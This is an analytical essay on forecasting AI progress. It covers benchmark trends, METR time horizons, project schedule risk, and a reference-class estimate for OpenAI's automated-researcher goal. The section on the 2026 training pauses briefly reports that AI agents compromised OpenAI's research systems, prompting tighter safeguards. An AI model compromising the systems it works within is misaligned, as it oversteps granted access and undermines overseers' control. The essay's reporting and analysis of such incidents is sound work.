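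Bolder predictions with nearer dates have already failed. *2025 in AI predictions* assesses several that were due by the end of 2025. It rates as "mostly false" Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Victor Taelin, who runs the small technology company HOC, had offered to bet "up to 100k" that HOC would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, but it did not. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, and none did.

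### Why do products slip when scores beat forecasts?

Part of the conflict arises because products are called late when they miss the company's own date, while benchmark scores are called early when they beat outsiders' forecasts. Suppose a company promises a model for June, outsiders expect it in December, and it comes out in September. The model is three months later than the company promised and three months earlier than outsiders expected.

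That can't be the whole explanation, because the same forecasters did better on some subjects than others. There are at least three other possibilities.

**A benchmark is often easier than the ability it stands for.** Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench was designed to measure AI's ability to do AI research, but its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. In DARPA's speech programme, the Harpy system likewise met its specification but was too slow for everyday use.

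Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of widely used tests in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. A high score on a faulty test can mean that a model has learned the test's quirks.

This helps explain why a good score isn't enough to make a good product, but not why the scores surprised forecasters. Steinhardt's forecasters were predicting the score on MATH, not whether AI could do a mathematician's job, so they should have accounted for how easy the test was. It also doesn't explain why revenue grew faster than forecast, since satisfying customers is harder than scoring well on a benchmark.

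**AI companies and forecasters have different incentives.** An early date can help a company raise money, while a tournament forecaster loses points for being too early or too late. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that about a 6% chance. Redwood's estimate came before METR's report, and the prediction isn't due yet, so Anthropic could still be right. But incentives are a plausible reason for at least some of this large gap.

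Incentives explain the early errors on benchmarks less well. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to guess low, and the Metaculus crowd guessed low on benchmarks but high on computing power. The AI Futures Project had no AI model to sell, yet its scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. Its members want governments to act soon, which may give them a different reason to prefer early dates, but they have moved their dates later when the evidence supported it.

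**A benchmark forecast can come true through any team's work, but a company has to deliver its own product.** If six companies each have a 30% chance of reaching a certain score by December, and their chances are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will. A particular company that has promised the same result still has only a 30% chance.

The events of 2026 fit this explanation well. Google cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and xAI still hadn't released Grok 5, but the best available scores kept rising because Anthropic and others released better models, as Google and OpenAI later did too. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading American companies are zero to two months apart, rather than the three to nine months in its scenario. With gaps that small, one company's delay barely affects the best available score.

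The older survey results also fit this pattern. DeepMind beat the Atari benchmark, and Facebook and Carnegie Mellon won at poker, but survey respondents did not have to predict which team would succeed.

The 88% is too high for real companies, because their chances aren't independent. They use similar methods and buy chips from the same suppliers, so a problem that stops one may stop all of them. Having many competitors also doesn't guarantee a surprise. Most leading companies were trying to improve their SWE-bench Verified scores in 2025, but the best score fell short of the forecast.

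The number of teams is the best-supported explanation for why companies can miss their dates without slowing the records. Incentives probably widen the gap for dates several years away. The difference between a test and real work helps explain why a model with excellent scores may still not be ready to sell.

None of the three fully explains why forecasters were so wrong about benchmarks in 2021 and 2022, because the forecasters knew what the tests were and that any team could set the record. They probably expected progress to continue at about its old rate just as it was speeding up. Epoch AI found that some people who gave low forecasts for Cybench made a similar mistake. In explaining their forecasts, they stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the trend in scores.

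This also matters for OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Some company is more likely to build one by then than OpenAI in particular, so a forecast that any company will do it shouldn't be quoted as support for OpenAI's goal.

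## Which parts of AI development can be scheduled by the month?

AI companies can schedule a data centre or a single training run roughly by the month, because they know the steps and can measure them. They can predict when a new AI ability will arrive only to within a year or so, and nobody can usefully predict when a research idea will come or when a safety review will reach a result. An automated researcher may depend on all of these, so a company could finish its data centres and training runs on time and still miss its target date for building one.

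### Data centres and training runs

Building a data centre is the part of AI development most like ordinary construction. It requires land, a grid connection, buildings, cooling and chips, all of which other builders have dealt with before. The most likely delays, such as a slow permit or a late electrical transformer, are also familiar, so a planner can find out how long they usually last.

Even so, people can reasonably give different opening dates for the same site. If the first of a site's eight buildings starts work in March and the last in December, the opening date depends on whether "open" means that one building is running or all of them are. Neither date shows what the company will achieve with the computing power.

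The length of a training run is mostly a matter of arithmetic:

time = operations needed / (chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use)

Suppose a training run needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the company has 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ a second at most. If it uses 40% of that capacity, the run takes about 87 days. If breakdowns cut that to 32%, the run takes about 109 days, a delay of about three weeks.

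The company can't use the formula to predict how many runs it will need. Google restarted the training of Gemini 3.5 Pro, for example, and no estimate of the length of one run would have included the restart.

### Why predicting loss doesn't date an ability

Companies can also forecast a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, before they train it. The loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as computing power grows.

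Suppose small runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power reach losses of 2.50, 2.30 and 2.14. These figures fit a floor of 1.50 plus a remainder that shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase in computing power:

loss = 1.50 + C^(−0.097)

where C is computing power. A run with 10,000 units should then reach a loss of about 1.91. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4, whose final loss it forecast from much smaller runs.

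But a planner can't tell from a loss of 1.91 whether the model can debug a program. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with debugging. Small improvements in accuracy per step can also have large effects on long tasks. A model that gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time completes the whole task about 11% of the time, while at 95% per step it completes the task about 60% of the time. To predict when the model will become useful, a planner would need to know how accuracy per step depends on loss, and the loss curve doesn't show that.

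After a model has learned to predict text, companies train it further with methods such as reinforcement learning, which can make it much better at programming. A forecast of the original loss doesn't include this improvement. The curve relates loss to computing power rather than to time, so even a perfect curve gives a date only if the company knows when it will have the chips.

Extrapolating test scores has a similar problem. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone extrapolating speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted the scores for 2015, but could not have known from those scores that reading comprehension would start to improve rapidly after 2016.

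### Dating an ability with METR's trend

METR's time horizon is probably the best attempt to tie AI abilities to dates. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced it and found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

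Anyone who accepts one of these rates can calculate when AI will reach a given threshold:

days to wait = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

A useful threshold for an automated researcher is a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released that February, had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, or 338 days at the faster rate and 498 at the slower one.

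A 50% success rate is low for a researcher. METR's analysis implies that the same model's 80% time horizon was a little over an hour, so reaching 167 hours at an 80% success rate would take more than seven doublings.

| Threshold | If the horizon doubles every 89 days | If it doubles every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| A month's work, 50% success | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| A month's work, 80% success | About November 2027 | About September 2028 |

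OpenAI's target of March 2028 falls between the two dates in the bottom row. The choice of success rate matters more than the choice of doubling time, because it moves the date by ten months with the shorter doubling time and fifteen with the longer one.

The starting point is also uncertain. Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Depending on which end of that interval and which doubling time is used, the 50% date could fall between June 2026 and November 2027.

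The projected dates also depend on which tasks METR includes. When its analyst left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, which would delay the dates by two or three months. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the analyst thought the gap mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the result.

A projection to a shorter threshold has done well so far. By the same formula, AI should have reached a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a working week, between July and September 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, have reached about that level. The article also gives a new doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), between the two rates in the table. This is only a rough check,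 because the account is third-hand and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

Other projections soon needed large revisions. In early 2025, the original paper's figures were a horizon of about 50 minutes and a doubling time of seven months, which implied that AI would complete month-long tasks in mid-2029. Within a year, the same method gave dates more than two years earlier.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar surprise on tasks that models have to do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had estimated that the time horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was released less than five months after that data ended, and they roughly estimated its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes.

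A trend's slope can also change, as METR's study of Anthropic showed. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a plot of the scores of every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased ones. The line became about twice as steep around October 2025. A forecaster who fitted a trend in September 2025 would have been wrong about Anthropic's progress within weeks, and couldn't have known it for months.

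### What the trend can't measure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR used until the autumn of 2026. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated how long the rest would take. None of the tasks would take a person more than 30 hours, so a threshold of 167 hours is far beyond anything METR had observed.

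METR's formula still gives an answer at that length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6, which implies that the model would complete about 18% of month-long tasks. But nobody had given it a month-long task, so the 18% is an extrapolation that METR has no data to check.

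METR has since tried to fix this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

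AI companies can most easily train models on software tasks with clear answers. A model can try a program thousands of times and learn from each failure, but it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. If a schedule predicts when AI will be able to complete month-long programming tasks, that date is therefore probably too early for month-long research.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that they were similar for mathematics and programming, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. If both horizons double every 89 days, these tasks will be about 16 to 19 months behind programming. If they double every 131 days, the lag will be about two years.

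Naam argues that the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work is growing. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete for its researchers at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. Five months is a short period, and the mix of tasks may have changed. But if he is right, planners can't predict when AI will do useful research by adding a fixed delay to the date they expect it to reach a given test score.

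### New research ideas

Small ideas can arrive at a fairly steady rate even though nobody can predict any one of them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps. They had made 78 of those steps by March 2026, averaging about three and a half a month.

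METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of work. A manager could use this estimate to plan a year of small improvements, although METR considers it very uncertain.

That doesn't help a company that needs one particular idea. Suppose its researchers have a 5% chance each month of working out how to give a model reliable long-term memory. They have a 10% chance of succeeding within two months and a 10% chance of still looking after 45 months. The median wait is 13 to 14 months, and if they have found nothing after a year, the median remaining wait is the same.

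AI could make ideas come faster, but there is little evidence that it has. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up NanoGPT training. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. People had already improved the starting code 78 times, so few easy gains remained.

Researchers at OpenAI give AI a little more credit for the company's latest model. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that one researcher who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

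Some of the researchers said that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. One had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for long. If he is right, the rate of new ideas may rise before March 2028 by an unknown amount, which makes the date more uncertain.

### Safety approval and the pauses of 2026

A company can schedule a safety test but not its result, and the test itself can take longer than the schedule allows. METR says its time-horizon evaluations typically take at least one or two weeks. In its safety goals for 2026, Anthropic warned that studying a new model's inner workings might take longer than the time available before release.

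A company can keep to its schedule by approving a model before the review is finished. Anthropic's goals allowed staff to start using a new model inside the company before the audit was complete, as long as the audit and another approval followed within a reasonable time. This avoids a delay, but if the audit finds a problem, staff will already have been using the model.

OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are the clearest example of a delay that no trend in abilities would have predicted. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to train models. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and researchers had to rearrange their work. For two weeks it did no reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power used for reinforcement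 learning on Astra went to testing the new safeguards.

On 7 August, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions that cut its share of the chips. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

A two-week pause is short compared with the uncertainty about abilities. If horizons double every 89 days, a 14-day pause makes the next model's horizon about 10% shorter than it would have been, and a three-month pause makes it about half as long. The September pause was harder to plan around because OpenAI tied its end to a result instead of a date.

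The pauses also took up researchers' time. OpenAI reports that its staff's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that it grew faster after the July incident. Some of the increase came from new employees, and some from researchers who moved from other projects.

In January 2026, METR fitted its doubling times to models that companies had already released. The trend includes the delays that were normal in those years, but it doesn't account for new kinds of delay. Pauses may become more common as models become more dangerous, although not every company will pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that in 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, partly because it could fall behind companies that carried on.

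### The Genesis Mission: deadlines in days

Some AI schedules are even finer than a month. In November 2025, an executive order by President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI and the government's own data and computers. It gave the Department of Energy deadlines counted in days, most of which Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* lists:

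| Days after the order | Task |
|---|---|
| 60 | List at least 20 important scientific challenges |
| 90 | Identify available computers, storage and networks |
| 120 | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 240 | Review laboratories that could run experiments directed by AI |
| 270 | Try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge |

The first four tasks are lists, plans and reviews. Officials can always finish a list by the sixtieth day because they can stop adding to it when time runs out, though the deadline limits how good the list can be.

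Only the last task, due in August 2026, involves getting something to work, and its wording is much softer than that of the others. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the Secretary of Energy to "seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability", and only "subject to available appropriations". The department would still comply with the order if it tried and failed, or if it lacked the money. The date is therefore a deadline for the attempt and doesn't predict when the capability will work.

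### Anthropic's dated safety goals

Anthropic's record is easier to check, because it publishes the original wording of its safety goals, their target dates and every change. GovAI describes these goals as non-binding. Anthropic's *Previous goals* covers those it set in February and April 2026 and has since completed or retired:

| Goal | First target date | Anthropic's stated confidence | Result |
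|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Done by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on storing customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Done on 29 March |
| Work out what an extremely secure research environment would need and cost | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None given | Done by 8 July |
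| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | None given | Done on time |
| Check training and behaviour systematically against Claude's constitution, its statement of principles | 1 October 2026 | Moderate to high | Partly done, retired on 19 October |
| Automate the search for ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Done on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic met four of the seven dates or missed them by no more than a day. The policy proposals may have been up to a week late. These goals were months away at most, so the record fits the pattern for product announcements, in which short-range dates are more reliable.

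The difficulty of the work doesn't explain which goals slipped. Anthropic had called the automated search "a research problem" and said progress might be hard to predict, but finished it almost three months early. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons with Anthropic's public competitions. The study of a secure environment needed only an inventory and a first estimate of costs and timing. Anthropic planned to finish it in 43 days but took 181, 4.2 times as long, because it moved people to other security work it considered more valuable.

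That was probably a sensible decision, but it shows why a forecaster can't judge a date from the task alone. An easy task may be late because something more important came up.

The goal on Claude's constitution is harder to score. Anthropic kept the document up to date and ran the behavioural assessments, but tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed. Anthropic announced this 18 days after the target date. It judged its own results throughout, although anyone can compare them with the original wording.

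The remaining goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* include a proposal on outside evaluators by 15 December 2026. By 15 January 2027, Anthropic also promises either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one. The January goal is harder to miss because, like the Genesis Mission's last deadline, it can be met without the result a reader would expect.

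The roadmap also ties safety work to a capability date. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have met most of its goals by then. But the largest security goal, a broad improvement of its defences, is due on 1 July 2027. If automation does arrive in early 2027, Anthropic could meet that deadline and still be too late to protect the models the defences were meant for.

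### Four phases in a row

A roadmap chains parts like these together, and the chance of finishing on time depends on how their delays combine. Suppose a plan has four phases, each scheduled for six months and equally likely to take less time or more. Suppose also that the length of each phase follows a lognormal distribution, so its natural logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of such phases would take between 3.6 and 9.9 months, and one in twelve would take more than a year.

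If the phases are independent, the chance that all four are on time is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

The whole project does better than that, with about a 36% chance of finishing within 24 months, because a phase that takes four months can make up for one that takes eight. The chance is still below 50% because a phase can run late by more than it can finish early. The median project takes about 26 months, and the planner would have to allow about 37 to be 90% sure of finishing.

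Finishing a phase early helps only if the next phase can start at once. If no phase can start before its planned date, perhaps because the chips or staff are busy elsewhere, time saved in one phase is lost while delays still carry over. The chance of finishing within 24 months then falls to about 21%.

All these figures assume that the typical phase takes as long as planned. If it takes 24% longer, as Budzier and Flyvbjerg found for public-sector IT projects, the 36% falls to about 12%.

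**Correlation.** Delays in AI development often have a common cause. A shortage of chips, or a planner who is too optimistic about everything, will affect every phase. The table shows what happens as the lengths of the phases become more closely related:

| Correlation between the phases (of log durations) | All four phases on time | Whole project within 24 months | Months needed for a 90% chance |
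|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 36% | 37 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 45% | 42 |
| 1 (all late or early together) | 50% | 50% | 46 |

Correlation between the lengths of phases raises the chance of finishing on time but makes the worst delays longer, because a slow first phase is less likely to be followed by a fast second one. It also makes the first phase more useful for predicting the rest. If the phases are closely related, a first phase that took nine months instead of six is a reason to expect the others to take nine as well. If they are independent, the delay leaves less time for the later phases but doesn't change how long they are likely to take.

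With independent phases, adding six months of spare time to the end of the plan raises the chance of meeting the new deadline to about 69%. Raising it to 80% takes about nine months. If the six months are instead split among the phases, a month and a half each, and no phase starts before its new planned date, the chance is only about 47%, because spare time left over from one phase can't be used in a later one. A shared reserve, like the one NASA can keep at headquarters, avoids some of this waste.

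Running phases side by side makes a project faster but its schedule less reliable. Suppose two teams do the first two phases at the same time, and then do the last two the same way. This shortens the plan from 24 months to 12. But each pair is finished only when its slower phase is, so the chance of meeting the 12-month deadline is about 14%. The median project takes between 16 and 17 months, almost ten months less than when the phases follow one another, and nearly nine in ten projects finish within the original 24 months.

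A company that planned its phases in sequence, then ran them in parallel without changing the deadline, would appear to keep to its schedule very well. More often, though, planners will be tempted to announce an earlier date. Some work also can't overlap. A company can build a data centre while its researchers test ideas on small models, but it has to train a model before it can test that model's safety.

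## How should a forecaster turn an announced date into a probability?

A forecaster should start with how late comparable projects finished, then adjust for evidence about the project in question. For OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, this method gives about a 20% chance when the goal was announced, and about 28% after OpenAI claimed to have its research intern. Both figures depend on assumptions, and other defensible inputs give starting chances from about 7% to 40%.

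### Reference class forecasting

The method comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which advised forecasters to ask how long similar projects usually take, as well as what difficulties the current one faces.

They explained why the second question alone misleads people. A building is on time only if no supplier is late, no workers strike and the weather is normal. If five such problems could each delay it, and each independently has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 41%. A planner who considers them one at a time will find each unlikely and may conclude that the building will be on time. People who add a margin for delays rarely add enough, because they stay close to their original estimate.

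Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out the method in three steps:

1. Choose a reference class of past projects, broad enough for useful statistics but narrow enough to resemble the new project.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution.

The forecaster doesn't have to guess what will go wrong.

Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story about a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team estimated it needed 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked its expert on curriculum development how similar teams had done from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had all taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and took eight years, more than three times its most pessimistic estimate. The expert had known about the other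 teams but hadn't thought of them when he made his estimate.

The amount a planner should add to an estimate depends on how much risk she will accept. For the British government, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi compared the planned and actual costs of 172 road projects. A planner who accepts a 50% chance of going over budget should add 15% to the estimate, one who accepts a 20% chance should add 32%, and one who accepts a 10% chance should add 45%. Dates work the same way, so a forecaster needs to say how likely the project is to meet the date she gives.

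Kahneman and Tversky's own version has five steps, because a forecaster usually knows something about the particular case as well. After choosing the class and finding its distribution, she makes her own estimate, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and moves hers towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if the predictions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. Suppose a publisher expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, and similar novels sell 4,000 on average. If she can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. Her corrected estimate is 8,800 copies.

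### Does the method improve estimates?

The evidence for reference class forecasting is favourable but limited. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic still found little empirical evidence on the accuracy of reference class forecasting in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* (2010).

In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) then tested reference class forecasting on data from real projects. They compared it with two common alternatives: Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model of the project many times with random delays, and earned value management, which extrapolates from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

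Even a brief reminder of how others have done can help. Flyvbjerg describes an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their classmates. The researchers asked another group about their own and their classmates' entrance scores before asking for the same prediction. That group's average prediction was 20% lower, though still too high.

The method can improve a forecast and still leave it badly wrong, as an early use shows. In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh put its cost at about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup used Flyvbjerg's data on rail projects to calculate that a budget of £400 million would have an 80% chance of being enough. According to doc.surf's *reference class forecasting*, the line opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £628 million in 2004 prices. If the finished line was comparable to the one planned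 in 2004, Arup's figure was £80 million closer than the promoters' but still £228 million too low. An 80% forecast should fail one time in five, so this doesn't discredit the method. Arup had also warned that its figure was probably low because the plans were at an early stage.

Flyvbjerg expects the method to help most with projects that are new to the planner but use familiar technology. He acknowledges that choosing a reference class is harder when the technology is unfamiliar, which is a problem for anyone forecasting when an automated researcher will arrive.

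### A worked estimate for March 2028

OpenAI announced its goal in late October 2025, 29 months ahead. The estimate needs three inputs, all of them assumptions:

- The typical project takes 1.4 times as long as planned. This is the figure for major American weapons, and lies between those for public-sector IT projects and early Cold War weapons.
- Overrun ratios follow a lognormal distribution with a log-spread of 0.5 (the standard deviation of the ratio's natural logarithm). About two-thirds of projects then take between 0.85 and 2.3 times as long as planned, and one in ten takes more than 2.7 times as long.
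- There is a 20% chance that OpenAI abandons the goal or redefines it so much that the original is never met. This needs a separate allowance because most overrun ratios cover only finished projects.

The chance that a project with these inputs finishes on time, before allowing for abandonment, is

Φ(ln(1 / 1.4) / 0.5) = Φ(−0.67) ≈ 25%

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the goal survives gives 20%.

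The same inputs give a probability for any later date:

| Deadline | Chance that OpenAI has an automated researcher |
|---|---|
| End of March 2028 | 20% |
| End of 2028 | 36% |
| End of 2029 | 53% |
| End of 2030 | 64% |

Of the remaining 36%, 16 points are for delivery after 2030 and 20 are for abandonment or redefinition.

If March 2028 passes and OpenAI is still working towards the original goal, the median further wait is about 19 months, until around October 2029. After another year without success, the median remaining wait is still about 16 months, because the short delays have been ruled out and a very long one is more likely.

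These waits assume that the work began when OpenAI announced the goal. If it began a year earlier, the plan was for 41 months rather than 29. The chance of finishing on time would be about the same, because it depends only on the ratio of actual to planned time, but the median wait after March 2028 would rise from 19 months to 26.

The answer is sensitive to the first two inputs. Every figure in this table includes the 20% allowance for abandonment or redefinition:

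| Typical overrun ratio | Log-spread 0.3 | Log-spread 0.5 | Log-spread 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the typical project is on time) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.24 (public-sector IT projects) | 19% | 27% | 32% |
| 1.4 (major American weapons) | 10% | 20% | 27% |
| 2.0 (projects at one software company) | 1% | 7% | 15% |

When the typical project finishes late, greater uncertainty makes it more likely that a project will meet its date. A wider spread of outcomes includes more very long delays, but also more projects that finish on time.

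The assumed chance of abandonment matters less. The chance of on-time delivery rises to 23% if that assumption is cut to 10%, and falls to 15% if it is raised to 40%, the share of curriculum teams that gave up.

An expert's opinion should usually move the estimate only a little. Suppose someone who follows OpenAI closely believes the work will take 29 months, and she can tell which of two research projects will take longer 65% of the time, which makes her ρ 0.3. The typical project in the class would take about 41 months. Kahneman and Tversky's formula lowers that estimate to about 37 months, or around the start of December 2028, and the chance of meeting the March date rises from 20% to about 24%.

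### What the intern milestone adds

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the goal will be met / chance of the evidence if it won't)

A 20% chance that OpenAI will meet its 2028 goal equals odds of 0.25. Suppose OpenAI was 95% likely to announce that it had its intern if it is going to meet that goal, and 60% likely if it isn't. The 60% is high because OpenAI wrote the definition and judged the result itself. After the announcement, the odds are 0.25 × 0.95 / 0.60, or about 0.40, which is a 28% chance.

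The table compares this with three other results that might have come out in September 2026. The percentages in the middle columns are again assumptions:

| Evidence | Chance if the 2028 goal will be met | Chance if it won't | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI says it succeeded | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| OpenAI admits it failed | 5% | 40% | 3% |
| An independent test finds success | 90% | 30% | 43% |
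| An independent test finds failure | 10% | 70% | 3% |

OpenAI's claim moves the estimate only eight points because the company would probably have made it whether or not it had met the milestone. An admission of failure would have been much more informative. Since nobody outside OpenAI has checked the milestone, 28% is the figure to use for now.

A sceptic might think OpenAI was 90% likely to claim success even if it was going to miss the 2028 goal. The announcement would then raise the sceptic's estimate that OpenAI will meet the goal only from 20% to 21%.

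If an independent test later confirms that the intern met its definition, the forecaster should replace the 28% with 43%. Applying the second update on top of the first would count the same success twice and give 54%.

The figures OpenAI published in November show that agents' unaided success has risen since March. If that rise was 90% likely in a world where OpenAI meets its goal and 75% likely in one where it doesn't, the estimate goes from 28% to 32%. Even 32% is a little too high, because some of the improvement came before September and probably contributed to the intern claim, which the 28% already takes into account.

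### No past project was quite like this one

The most common objection to this method is that an automated researcher has no precedent, so no reference class fits it. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts are "essentially unique", and one of their examples was the date by which researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Finding that cure seems at least as similar to developing AGI as a weapons programme is.

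They suggested avoiding the problem by forecasting a different quantity. The costs of a new aircraft and a new computer are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they went over budget are easier to compare, because both depend on how realistic planners are. The estimate above does the same with time. It uses weapons projects only to estimate how far ambitious planners tend to miss their dates, not how long it takes to build an AI researcher.

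That answers only half of the objection. Besides being 40% too optimistic about a method that works, a planner can choose a method that will never reach the goal. Only the allowance for abandonment covers that second mistake, so a forecaster who doubts that today's methods can produce an AI researcher should make it much larger than 20%. Raising it to 50% lowers the chance of delivery by March 2028 to 13%.

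The opposite problem is that several classes fit about equally well. With a log-spread of 0.5, a forecaster who chooses public-sector IT projects gets 27%, and one who chooses the single software company gets 7%. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes the choice as "both art and science". A biased forecaster can also try each class and publish the answer she likes best.

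She can guard against this by listing the classes before she calculates anything, then averaging the results. Weighting IT projects, recent weapons, Cold War weapons and the software company equally gives about 18%. Equal weights are arbitrary, but a critic can see them and propose others.

A related complaint is that a method based on past averages will never predict anything extraordinary. Flyvbjerg concedes that it may miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional. If ten companies announce revolutionary plans and two succeed, someone who believed all ten would have predicted both successes but been wrong about the other eight.

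### AI is speeding up AI research

A more serious objection is that earlier planners had no tool that could do part of the research. If AI speeds up its own development, forecasts based on past overruns will overestimate future delays.

If, from January 2027, 14 months into its 29-month plan, OpenAI gets the 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic, the last 15 months would contain 25.5 months of work at the old pace. The chance of meeting the March 2028 date would then rise from 20% to 38%. Adding the evidence from the intern milestone would bring it to just under 50%.

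OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. If AI speeding up research explains the whole difference, progress is 17% faster, and the chance rises only from 20% to 25%. The two estimates cover overlapping periods and may not use the same data, so the difference might not reflect a speed-up at all.

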